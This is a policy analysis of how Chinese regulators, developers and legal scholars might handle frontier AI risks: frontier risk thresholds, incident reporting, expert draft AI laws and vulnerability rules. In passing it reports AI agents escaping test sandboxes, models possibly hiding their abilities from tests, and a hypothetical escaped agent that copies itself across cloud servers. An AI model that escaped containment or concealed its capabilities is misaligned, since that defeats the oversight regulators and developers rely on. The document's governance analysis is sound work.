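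The next step would depend on the sector. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and may require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the ministries prefer self-assessment, information reporting and industry rules. Recalls would add significantly to the filing system because they apply to products already in use. However, as with the Framework's grading by scenario, it is unclear where an unreleased frontier model would fit.

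The ministries also want companies to share information and early warnings about weaknesses in the agent supply chain, such as a faulty plug-in that many products use. They propose voluntary credit ratings in which concealing defects would count against a company. This would give companies some reason to disclose them, although a developer could avoid the penalty by staying out of the scheme.

Regulators had acted on agent behaviour earlier in the year. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. In March 2026 CNCERT warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body, told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down any that behaved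 abnormally. Zhang and colleagues see this as a limited example of emergency measures for autonomous AI. It shows that Chinese officials will act before a disaster, at least when the concern is data security and the users are state-controlled organisations.

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts find the more extreme scenarios for agents unrealistic. They say the scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or switch it off. These are good precautions, but they only work if the agent cannot get around them. Two months after the policy appeared, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. In August, according to The Standard, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had bypassed a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute.

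Officials also have economic reasons not to restrict agents too much. The State Council wants adoption of agents and similar products to exceed 70% by 2027, and the CAC presented the policy as a way to carry out that programme.

The mandatory agent standard could turn some of this guidance into duties. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the world's first. The authorities do not appear to have published a draft or a timetable. The May policy supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. If the drafters focus on the same uses, they may write rules only for finished products. To cover an agent that escapes during a test, they would also have to tell developers how to isolate unreleased systems, what records to keep and when to report a breach.

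### Yellow lines and red lines

The most developed Chinese proposal for triggering action based on a model's capabilities is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. They offer it as a template that other developers can adopt voluntarily. Of the risks it covers, only persuasion and manipulation overlap much with content security. The others are cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

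For each risk, a yellow line serves as an early warning and a red line marks a level of danger that the drafters consider unacceptable. Developers can release a model that stays below the yellow line with routine precautions. For biological weapons, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer uses scaling laws to predict what the model will be able to do. These are statistical relationships between a model's performance and the data and computing power used to train it.
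2. Before release, testers give the model WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills that biologists use in research.
3. If the results approach the yellow line, the developer adds safeguards and oversight before going any further, and controls who can use the model.
4. If the developer concludes that the model would lower the "barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", the model has crossed the red line. The developer should then suspend its development or release.
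5. If the model does go on sale, the developer continues to monitor it.

The fourth step requires the most judgment, because the red line describes a real-world effect and the tests measure something narrower. A model may answer exam questions about viruses well but be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues recommend human uplift studies, which measure how much more people can do with a model than with the other tools available to them. These studies come closer to measuring the effect the red line describes, but they take longer than question sets, and a developer in a hurry to release may not want to wait. Tests can also understate the danger if a model hides its abilities, as TC260 acknowledged in the Framework's third edition.

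In an early round of tests, the laboratory found that some leading models had reached the yellow zone but none had crossed a red line. Models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### What developers have promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and Zhipu, endorsed the AI Industry Alliance's AI Safety Commitments. According to AI Safety in China, the companies promised to fund safety teams, test their models rigorously, and protect their data and infrastructure. They also promised to advance research on frontier risks, particularly in agents and robots, to be more transparent, and to allow outside oversight.

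The closest thing to a trigger is the companies' promise to manage "security vulnerabilities and other risks" and take "timely measures for remediation". Each company can decide which risks are serious enough and what to do about them. A company that found its model could help make a pathogen could withhold the model, add a filter or continue testing, and still claim to have kept its promise.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which works closely with the alliance, followed up by asking the companies to send details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. It cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples. This was a form of risk information sharing, although the companies were reporting to a government-affiliated institute, not the public.

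The commitments changed in July 2025, at a World AI Conference session convened by CnAISDA, China's network of AI safety institutions. The new version calls on companies to assess "the abuse of AI systems in frontier fields" and prevent abuse in high-risk situations. Five companies that had not signed in December joined. Zhang and colleagues read the new wording as a "possible nod" to catastrophic misuse. That seems fair, since the wording doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks and companies can interpret it narrowly.

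Three Chinese developers had already made more demanding promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI agreed, along with 17 other companies, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three has done so. Eight of the 20 signatories, including Western companies, failed to keep this promise.

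Disclosure of test results is poor too. A Concordia AI survey of 13 Chinese developers, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that only three had published results from their risk evaluations. Without these results, outsiders cannot tell whether a company ran the tests it promised or whether its model came close to a dangerous level.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Several people also argued that American restrictions on computing power left laboratories with fewer resources for testing. If most developers do only the safety work that regulators require, further voluntary commitments are unlikely to change much.

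### Thresholds as a condition of release

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make capability tests compulsory. They propose that every frontier developer adopt a frontier safety policy with four parts: dangerous capability thresholds, safeguards planned for each threshold, a commitment to test for the capabilities, and contingency plans for emergencies. The policy is based on an "if-then" commitment, in which the company decides what it will do before it knows the test results.

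For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds. It therefore activated stricter protections, which improved the security of the model's weights and made the model harder to trick into giving dangerous answers. A rule that applies in cases of doubt is useful because capability tests rarely give a definite answer.

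The proposal would fit into the first two phases of China's emergency system. During prevention and preparedness, developers would write their thresholds and safeguards, share information with one another about threats and weaknesses, and set up channels to the authorities. During monitoring and early warning, they would test their models at set intervals and watch for suspicious user requests. Cloud companies would look for signs of an AI copying itself on their servers.

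Zhang and colleagues compare this to how China's earthquake authorities monitor seismic activity. The comparison helps explain why monitoring has to start early. But seismic instruments detect the ground movement itself, whereas a capability test only estimates what people could do with a model.

The legal basis would be the existing registration system for generative AI. A provider must already keep documents on its training data and monitoring plans, and its model must pass an assessment of the 31 risks. Regulators would add a frontier safety policy to the required documents, with several thresholds above the model's current abilities. They could set these thresholds themselves or leave them to developers, as California does. Regulators would also add catastrophic risk tests to the assessment, and could use the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests.

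This is the strongest of the capability proposals because it uses a power that regulators already have. A company that wanted to release a chatbot would have to show not only that the model handled political content correctly, but also that it could not provide dangerous help with a pathogen. The check would be especially valuable for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

However, the registration system would miss some important cases. A specialised biology model sold only to laboratories might not need to register, because it has little influence on the public. Registration also comes too late for an agent that escapes during training. A developer could keep testing regularly under its safety policy, but regulators would need another way to check models it used only internally.

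Companies can also easily weaken safety policies they write themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as an argument for binding rules. Yet even under a binding rule, a company that chose its own thresholds could set them so high that its models never reached them. Regulators could prevent this by setting minimum thresholds for the worst risks, but they would have to update them as tests and models changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the dangers of rigid government rules and of companies that fail to report problems.

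It is uncertain how much political support the proposal would get. Asia Society found that Chinese authorities were still mainly concerned with content, and concluded that proposals based on loss of control were unlikely to make progress. It saw more promise in cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The CAC's September 2026 warning about loss of control suggests this assessment may be a little too pessimistic. Still, a test for whether a model helps with weapons would probably be easier to introduce first, because officials can picture the attacker and Chinese law already treats the attack as a crime.

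### Who acts if prevention fails?

Even a well-written safety policy mostly covers what one company does with its own model. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that this leaves society unprepared for cases where prevention fails. Safeguards that work 99% of the time would still be unlikely to contain every failure in a complex system. In a crisis, developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would have to act together, possibly without ever having discussed their plans.

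Mengesha attributes the problem to incentives. Everyone benefits from a better response, but the company that prepares for one pays for it. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments based on climate policy, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When they did not know exactly how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha expects the same of AI developers who disagree about where the danger begins and do not know how others will respond.

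Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, such as a model that copies itself outside its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating when they would act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts, then update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. Companies with good plans might get access to public computing resources or government contracts. Some could post a bond that they would lose if they did not act as promised.

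Suppose an escaped agent rents servers from two Chinese cloud companies. One deletes the agent's files immediately, while the other waits for a police order. Each response might be reasonable on its own, but the deletion could destroy records that investigators need to find the remaining copies, and the delay could give the agent time to make more. A registry would probably have revealed this conflict before the agent escaped.

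Mengesha writes about frontier AI in general, not China, and still regards prevention as the most valuable investment. But the criticism also applies to the Chinese proposal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies mainly serve the first two emergency phases. For the response phase, they suggest that developers restrict access to a dangerous model, cloud companies cut off its computing power, and companies call on pre-vetted experts. They also recommend regular simulations. These suggestions are sensible, but they do not settle who acts first or who decides when two plans conflict.

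In China, TC260's 2025 standard already directs providers to prepare plans for security emergencies. If regulators collected these plans and compared them with those of cloud companies and CNCERT, they would have much of what Mengesha proposes without creating a new institution. They would need to keep the plans confidential because they could show attackers how long each company would take to respond.

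### Risk scores and a delayed release

Concordia AI has tried to provide the regular measurements that a threshold system needs. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests Chinese and foreign models and gives each a Risk Index for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia AI repeats its assessments as new models appear, because one-off evaluations cannot show how risks change over time.

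An earlier report, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, found that the highest index recorded by any model had risen over one year in all four areas:

| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risk | 38% |
| Cyberattack | 31% |
| Chemical risk | 17% |

These figures track the record high, which can never fall, so they show how dangerous the worst model had become, not whether models in general were getting riskier. The index for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in every area, while the index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and later fell for cyberattack.

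The 2026 results are more worrying. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform in July, so this increase may not be directly comparable with the earlier percentages. Crossing the threshold also does not legally require developers to change anything or regulators to respond.

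In the same month, the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) delayed releasing the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 because the model's capabilities posed a cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Concordia AI described this as a staged release. The delay extended the period in which Z.ai could cut off an attacker.

Z.ai had reason to be careful. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports the company's claim that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. Z.ai also said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and in widely used VMware and Apache software.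 All these claims come from Z.ai, which had a commercial interest in making the model look powerful.

GLM-5.3 was much less impressive in general knowledge. It correctly answered 42.3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, and did worse than some older American models. A regulator who graded models by overall intelligence, as TC260's Framework suggests, might therefore have underestimated the risk. Separate thresholds for each dangerous capability would have been more likely to identify it.

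Z.ai presented the model as a benefit to defenders, and some evidence supports this. Hugging Face used an earlier open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less useful, according to The Standard. But attackers can use open models too. In the week of the GLM-5.3 announcement, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A delay can help defenders if software makers use the time to fix the flaws the model has found.

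The decision is an encouraging sign that a Chinese developer will accept some commercial cost to reduce a frontier risk. Z.ai may not be alone, since Concordia AI reported in October that Moonshot AI had curbed offensive cyber use of its Kimi models. But Z.ai is also one of the three Chinese companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and had not done so. Without one, outsiders could not tell which test result had justified the delay or what would make it safe to release the model. The proposal by Zhang and colleagues would have required Z.ai to write down its threshold before testing the model and allowed the CAC to check the release against it.

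## What would the expert drafts of an AI law require?

A statute could make such tests binding on every developer. China's legislature has not published a draft AI law, but legal scholars have written several. The best known is the Model AI Law, from a team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. The main alternative is the Scholars' Draft of March 2024, from a group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. Companies have no duty to follow any of these drafts.

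Some of the drafters have ties to the government, however. Zhou's team worked on a government-funded project, according to the University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China’s expert draft AI law*. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that government advisers on AI legislation helped write version 2.0. One of the seven drafters of the Scholars' Draft works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which follows up on companies' safety commitments.

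According to the University of Cologne, expert drafts are typically a first step towards a Chinese law, but legislators have relied on them to varying degrees. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that academic debate on AI seemed to have little influence on policy. The drafts are therefore better evidence of what Chinese legal experts find reasonable than of what the legislature will pass.

### Reporting an incident

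*Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which Concordia AI translated and DigiChina published, sets separate duties for the company that develops an AI system and the provider that offers it to users. After a security incident, the developer must fix the problem and notify providers. The provider must deal with the incident, inform users and report to the authorities on how the incident happened, how far it spread and what the provider has done about it.

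A provider that discovers a fault must also tell the developer, which must immediately check whether the fault arose during development. If so, the developer must warn its other providers and suspend or withdraw the product until it has solved the problem. Suppose a bank finds that strangers can take over its AI assistant through a weakness in the underlying model. The developer would have to warn a hospital using the same model, even if no one had attacked the hospital yet.

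Only the provider has to report to the government, which is a weakness. An agent that escaped from a laboratory before release might not have a provider yet, and the article on incidents would not require its developer to tell any official.

The Scholars' Draft (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*) closes this gap. It would require both developers and providers to report major AI security incidents to the "main oversight department", and to report every incident involving "critical AI". Providers that discover a customer using their service illegally would also have to warn the customer or cut off access, keep records and inform the regulator. A company that discovered its chatbot had helped a customer plan a chemical attack would have to report this even if the attack never took place. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law has no equivalent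 rule on customers.

Neither draft sets a deadline in hours or defines a security incident. Both leave the details to later regulations, which would have to specify whether an escape that harmed nobody counts as one. TC260's Response Guide also handles this question poorly.

| | Model AI Law, version 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | Provider; the developer notifies providers (Art. 34) | Developer and provider (Arts. 43, 56) |
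| To whom | The responsible government body, and usually users | The main oversight department for AI |
| How fast | No fixed deadline | "Promptly" |
| Risk monitoring | Companies monitor risks; the national AI regulator sets up warnings (Arts. 34, 51) | Companies monitor weaknesses and attacks; regulators issue warnings (Arts. 41, 63) |
| Emergency plans | A response mechanism is a condition of a permit (Art. 25) | Required for critical AI; regulators write their own plan and hold drills (Arts. 56, 62, 63) |
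| Suspension | By the developer until it fixes a fault, or by order of the regulator (Arts. 34, 54) | By the company when necessary, or as a penalty (Arts. 56, 82) |
| Special duties | Permits for listed AI; outside supervision of foundation models (Arts. 24, 43) | Yearly assessments of critical AI; safety tests for general-purpose AI (Arts. 54, 77) |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Art. 61) | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover (Art. 82) |
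| Leniency | For effective compliance programmes (Art. 69) | For effective compliance programmes and cooperation (Art. 93) |
| Excluded activities | No general exclusion | Scientific research, free and open-source AI, personal use (Art. 95) |

The top fines are far above the Emergency Response Law's limit of 1 million yuan. Under version 1.0, regulators could fine a company up to 4% of its revenue whenever it developed or provided AI without a required permit or beyond the permit's scope. For a company with revenue of 10 billion yuan, the maximum would be 400 million yuan (about $56 million). For other violations, both drafts reserve fines on this scale for serious cases. After an ordinary failure to report, a company would first get a warning and an order to correct the problem. It would be fined up to 1 million yuan only if it refused.

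Leniency could encourage or discourage reporting. Under version 1.0, a company whose compliance programme passed an evaluation could avoid punishment altogether, and prosecutors could decide not to bring a criminal case. The Scholars' Draft also expects the company to cooperate with investigators and accept its penalty. Both drafts give companies a reason to build good internal systems, but neither promises leniency specifically for reporting a near miss. Version 1.0 comes closer because it requires regulators to consider whether the company notified them when deciding on a fine.

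### Who could stop a model?

The Model AI Law gives regulators clearer power to intervene than the other expert draft does. Under Article 54, officials who discover "significant risks" or incidents can summon a developer or provider, demand an explanation and require an outside audit. If officials think the company's activities may cause harm, the national AI regulator can order the company to suspend them. This applies to development as well as to finished services, so officials could act on a dangerous capability in an unreleased model.

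Officials would still have to find out about the problem first. The same article also lets a company avoid suspension if it promises to correct the problem within a set period and can prevent harm in the meantime. That is reasonable for a recruitment program that discriminates against women. But if an agent were copying itself to outside servers, officials might have only hours to decide whether to believe the promise.

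The Scholars' Draft mostly leaves the decision to interrupt a critical AI's operation to its developers and providers, who "may" do so when necessary and must resume promptly once they have removed the risk. Regulators can halt a business as a penalty for serious violations, or seize equipment if they have evidence that someone used it for illegal AI activities. Neither power fits a case where a developer has obeyed the law but still lost control of its model.

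The draft's one emergency power over computing facilities is meant to keep them running. When a data centre faces significant risks, provincial or national authorities can hand it to another operator. To make a data centre stop running an escaped model, officials would probably still need the general powers in the Emergency Response Law.

The Scholars' Draft does better on preparation. It would require companies with critical AI to have an emergency plan, a dedicated security department and a named person in charge, whose contact details the regulator would hold. Regulators would carry out random inspections and organise regular drills with providers. In an incident, officials would at least know whom to call and might already have practised with that person.

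### Permits, size thresholds and capability tests

Version 1.0 would create a Negative List of AI products and services that nobody may develop or offer without a permit. Applicants would have to show that they had safety specialists, technical means of control and an emergency response mechanism suited to the risks. The regulator would have 10 working days to conduct a preliminary review and normally 45 days to decide. A developer would have to apply again if technical improvements changed the system's risks.

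If the list included frontier models, a laboratory would need approval before training one. The current filing system applies much later. A permit would not stop an agent from escaping during a test, but the regulator would already know about the project and could have required better isolation.

The law's effect would depend on what goes on the list, which the drafters left to the regulator. The regulator would weigh AI's economic and social importance against the harm that could follow if a system were "attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired and utilized". A model that terrorists had stolen would clearly meet this test. The wording fits less well when a model causes harm on its own initiative or gives dangerous help to an ordinary customer.

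Providers with a permit would also have to ensure that people could intervene or take over at any time. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a contributor from Concordia AI saw this rule and those on foundation models as evidence of some convergence between Chinese and international experts on frontier risks, but added that it remained to be seen how the safeguards would be put into practice. The rule on human intervention covers only products and services in operation, so it would not apply to laboratory tests.

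Version 1.0 requires developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, to set up a risk management system and an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders. They must also publish a social responsibility report every year. Zhou Hui (2024), in *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*, later explained that developers are important to this kind of regulation because they are well placed to discover, assess and reduce a model's risks. But they also have interests of their own, struggle to assess risks and often lack enough computing power for tests. Outside supervisors could help counter a company's self-interest, but they would do little about the shortage of computing power.

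The Scholars' Draft identifies critical AI partly by size. A foundation model qualifies when it reaches a certain level of "compute, parameters, and scale of use", but the draft gives no figures. Computing power is easy to measure before release but is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained for hacking might fall below the threshold while a much larger, safer one exceeded it. If a model has to meet all three criteria, an unreleased one might not qualify because it has no users.

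Article 77 of the same draft comes closer to a capability trigger. It requires developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to align their systems with human values, assess their safety regularly "based on risks and system capabilities", and report the results to the regulator. The draft defines AGI as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in multiple fields. This definition probably includes today's leading chatbots, whereas the term usually refers to a future system that can match people at most intellectual work.

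A regulator would therefore learn about a dangerous capability before anyone used it, which neither the Response Guide nor the cybersecurity plan would achieve. But the article doesn't specify what should happen next. The draft sets no level of danger at which the developer must add safeguards or stop, whereas the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed such red lines a year later.

### What the exemptions would leave out

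The Scholars' Draft would apply to AI development but not to "AI scientific research activities", and it does not define the boundary between them. If an agent escaped while engineers were testing a new training method, the developer could plausibly call the test research. If regulators agreed, the developer would have no duty under this law to activate an emergency plan or report the escape. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law has no such exemption and explicitly covers researchers, although its reporting rule fails in the same case for a different reason.

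The exemption for free and open-source AI could have a larger effect, since many of China's leading developers release their models openly. A company that sold access to an open model on its own servers would probably still have duties as a provider of that service. But if an attacker downloaded the model and ran it privately, the developer would have no incident to report. A separate article protects providers of open-source foundation models from sharing liability when others use their models illegally. A developer might avoid the capability assessments in Article 77 if it planned from the start to release the model for free.

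The lead drafters, Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, have since acknowledged part of this problem in a 2025 *Science* article written with Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. AI Safety in China reports that they credited the existing exemptions for research and open-source models with creating a good environment for innovation. They also warned that misuse of open-source models could pose "extreme risks" and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. They urged Chinese developers to be more transparent about their safety measures and to support their claims with evidence.

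This position is notable coming from Zhang, whose group had proposed exempting free and open-source AI altogether, and from an employee of DeepSeek, which owes much of its fame to open models. It is still only advice, and to make it law the drafters would have to narrow the exemption, for example by requiring capability tests before a developer publishes the weights of a frontier model.

Such a change might meet political resistance. Trivium China (2026) reports that Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open source in his July 2026 speech, and attributes this to the chance to bring foreign users onto Chinese technology. Before the speech, some observers had speculated that safety concerns would force regulators to stop open releases. A test that delayed a few of the most capable models would be easier to reconcile with Xi's commitment than a general ban.

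### Later versions and the 2026 drafts

Zhou's team issued version 1.1 of the Model AI Law in September 2023 and version 2.0 in April 2024. Version 2.0 distinguished more clearly between AI on the Negative List, which would need a permit, and all other AI, which would only need to be registered. The purpose was to spare the industry excessive compliance costs, according to *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

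Version 3.0, from March 2025, kept the permits and added protection for whistleblowers. According to AI Safety in China, Article 70 covers people who report potential major harm, security risks or legal violations, such as deliberately distorting a safety assessment. Companies would need internal reporting channels, central government departments would set up their own, and anyone who retaliated would face penalties.

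This is the most useful change for frontier AI because a whistleblower does not have to wait for an incident. If a laboratory hid test results showing that its model could help make a pathogen, an engineer could tell the government directly. The rule would also partly make up for version 1.0's lack of a reporting duty for developers. But officials could not rely on it for early warning, since it works only when someone inside the company is willing to take the risk of reporting.

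The team also added ethics reviews for public bodies, rules for AI that runs on users' own devices, and regular government reviews of rules that hinder innovation or compromise safety. Developers of open-source models could train them on copyrighted online material unless the creators opted out. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, in which Zhou, Cao and colleagues describe the draft, also emphasises tax incentives for smaller companies and a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI. AI Safety in China concludes that the team did not significantly refine its earlier safety proposals, perhaps because it considered them sufficient.

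A third group, made up of Zhejiang University's law school and three legal research institutes, released version 1.0 of its own expert draft in October 2026. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduces the draft through three everyday disputes: an illustrator finds a company has trained a model on her work without permission, a chatbot gives a wrong answer, and a victim of a face-swapped video needs evidence for a legal claim. Scholars told Caixin that the draft protects users' rights and responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on smaller firms.

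These are harms to individuals, and existing courts can deal with them after they occur. Removing pre-launch procedures could also conflict with capability tests, which are most useful before launch. The drafters could avoid this conflict by simplifying the rules for ordinary products and reserving the demanding tests for a small number of frontier models. AI Safety in China referred to "expert draft AI Laws" in the plural on 15 October, so the Zhejiang text was probably not the only new one.

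### Where legislation stands

The State Council planned to submit a draft AI law to the legislature in 2024, according to Akin Gump, but no public bill followed. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that the National People's Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, again without publishing an official draft. Inclusion in a work plan means that the subject is under consideration, but it does not commit legislators to a single comprehensive law.

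There is some pressure to move faster. Quan Heng, Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and several other deputies to the congress have proposed a comprehensive law, and Geopolitechs notes that the congress's website reposted an article about the proposal. In July 2026 an editor's note in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) said that China intended to accelerate legislation, and later that month the state planning agency promised the same, but neither gave a date.

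Meanwhile, legislators added AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Under the new Article 20, in force since 1 January 2026, the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article also encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity.

Article 20 is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the state should do. AI Safety in China points out that the article creates no new binding obligations for developers and does not address specific dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. It therefore would not add any reporting requirements for a company that lost control of a model. According to Legal 500, the article has some value because it gives AI governance a place in national law and provides a basis for later regulations. The CAC could,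 for example, cite it when issuing rules on risk monitoring.

### One AI law or many amendments?

Supporters of a single law argue that China's current rules are scattered. Wang Yi, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writes in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that AI provisions in different laws lack a common purpose, leaving some matters without rules and others under several regulators. Wang wants a dedicated law built around public trust. The *Science* paper also proposed harmonising and simplifying existing rules, possibly through one AI law. A single law would help developers in an emergency by giving them one definition of an incident and one office to call.

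In 2024, a Beihang University journal published *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a discussion by drafters of both main proposals. The journal's editors wrote that faster legislation had become the mainstream academic position, but that the law's goals, structure and specific rules remained highly controversial.

The two main drafts differ on structure. Zhou's team would create a National AI Office, while Zhang's group would leave supervision to existing departments under a coordination mechanism. A single law that took Zhang's approach would not by itself end competition between regulators.

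Opponents of an early law worry that AI is changing too fast. A commentary from Fudan University warns that a hurried law might fail to keep up and have little effect. It notes that even the European Union, which has some of the strictest rules, proposed in 2025 to relax parts of them. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, said in People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* that trying to write perfect rules for a young technology was unrealistic and might stifle it.

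Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* argues for legislating step by step, because industries face very different risks, so rules for each sector can be more precise, and because courts and local pilot programmes can provide experience for a later national law. Its priorities for the next three to five years include data, liability and stronger legal backing for algorithm registration and security assessments, but not emergency response or loss of control.

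Zhang Linghan led one of the drafts but now defends much of the gradual approach. In two essays in state newspapers, summarised by AI Safety in China, she argues that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints and that work on AI law is evolving rather than stalling. She says AI requires changes throughout the legal system, and that legislators can make some of them while revising other statutes, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law.

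Gradual change could work well for many parts of emergency response. Legislators could add frontier developers to the businesses that must write detailed plans under the Emergency Response Law, and the CAC could extend its network incident reporting to cover escaped agents. Neither step would require settling the disputes over copyright and other issues that have complicated work on a general law.

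Laboratory work is harder to cover in this way, because most of China's AI rules apply only once a company offers a service. Officials would need a new legal basis to require a permit before training, or to see the results of capability tests on models that developers use only internally. A short law on frontier models could provide that basis without waiting for a comprehensive AI law, but the published drafts all propose comprehensive laws.

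## Could the 2021 vulnerability rules cover flaws in AI models?

China already has one compulsory system for reporting technical dangers before they cause harm. Under the Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since 1 September 2021, companies must tell the industry ministry about a security flaw in their products within two days. If the rules also covered AI models, officials might learn of some problems that the incident rules miss. The Provisions are well suited to the software around a model, but much less so to the model itself.

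### What the Provisions require

The industry ministry, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued the Provisions. 汉坤 explains that the CAC coordinates the work, the industry ministry manages vulnerabilities in general, and the police pursue people who exploit them. The rules apply to companies that provide network products (hardware and software), to network operators, and to anyone who finds, collects or publishes vulnerabilities.

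A provider that learns of a flaw must verify it and report it to the ministry's platform, the NVDB. The report gives the product's name, model and version, and describes the flaw's technical features, possible harm and reach, according to SESEC. The platform passes the information to a police notification centre and to CNCERT. The provider must also fix the flaw, tell affected users how to protect themselves, and alert the supplier if the problem lies in a component. HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* adds that companies must keep a channel open for outside reports and store its logs for at least six months.

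The Provisions place the two-day reporting deadline on product providers, and require network operators only to verify and repair flaws in their own systems. The developer of an AI model would therefore have to report a flaw, but a hospital running the model would not. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, instead applies the deadline to network operators.

Researchers have no express duty to report to the government, but the Provisions limit what they may publish and when. They may not publish a flaw before the provider has a fix, unless the provider agrees and the ministry and the police assess the case first. They may not exaggerate a flaw's danger or release tools for exploiting it. Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products* notes that publication also needs official approval during major national events.

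Article 9 also bans giving undisclosed vulnerability information to any overseas organisation or individual other than the product's provider. For example, a researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in Apple's browser may tell Apple, but may not tell the American cybersecurity agency, or another foreign company whose browser has the same weakness, until the information is public.

### Where the reports go

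The main evidence on how the rules work comes from *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The study examined the ministry's platform from the outside, using its help pages, membership lists, procurement records and other official documents. It also compared how many flaws Chinese databases published before and after the rules took effect.

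Cary and Del Rosso found that vulnerability data from the platform can reach organisations that carry out hacking. CNCERT shares the data with technical partners, which are supposed to build it into their security services. These partners included a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem, and a university centre that studies both attack and defence. Cary and Del Rosso argue that such organisations would be "negligent" not to use the reports in their operations.

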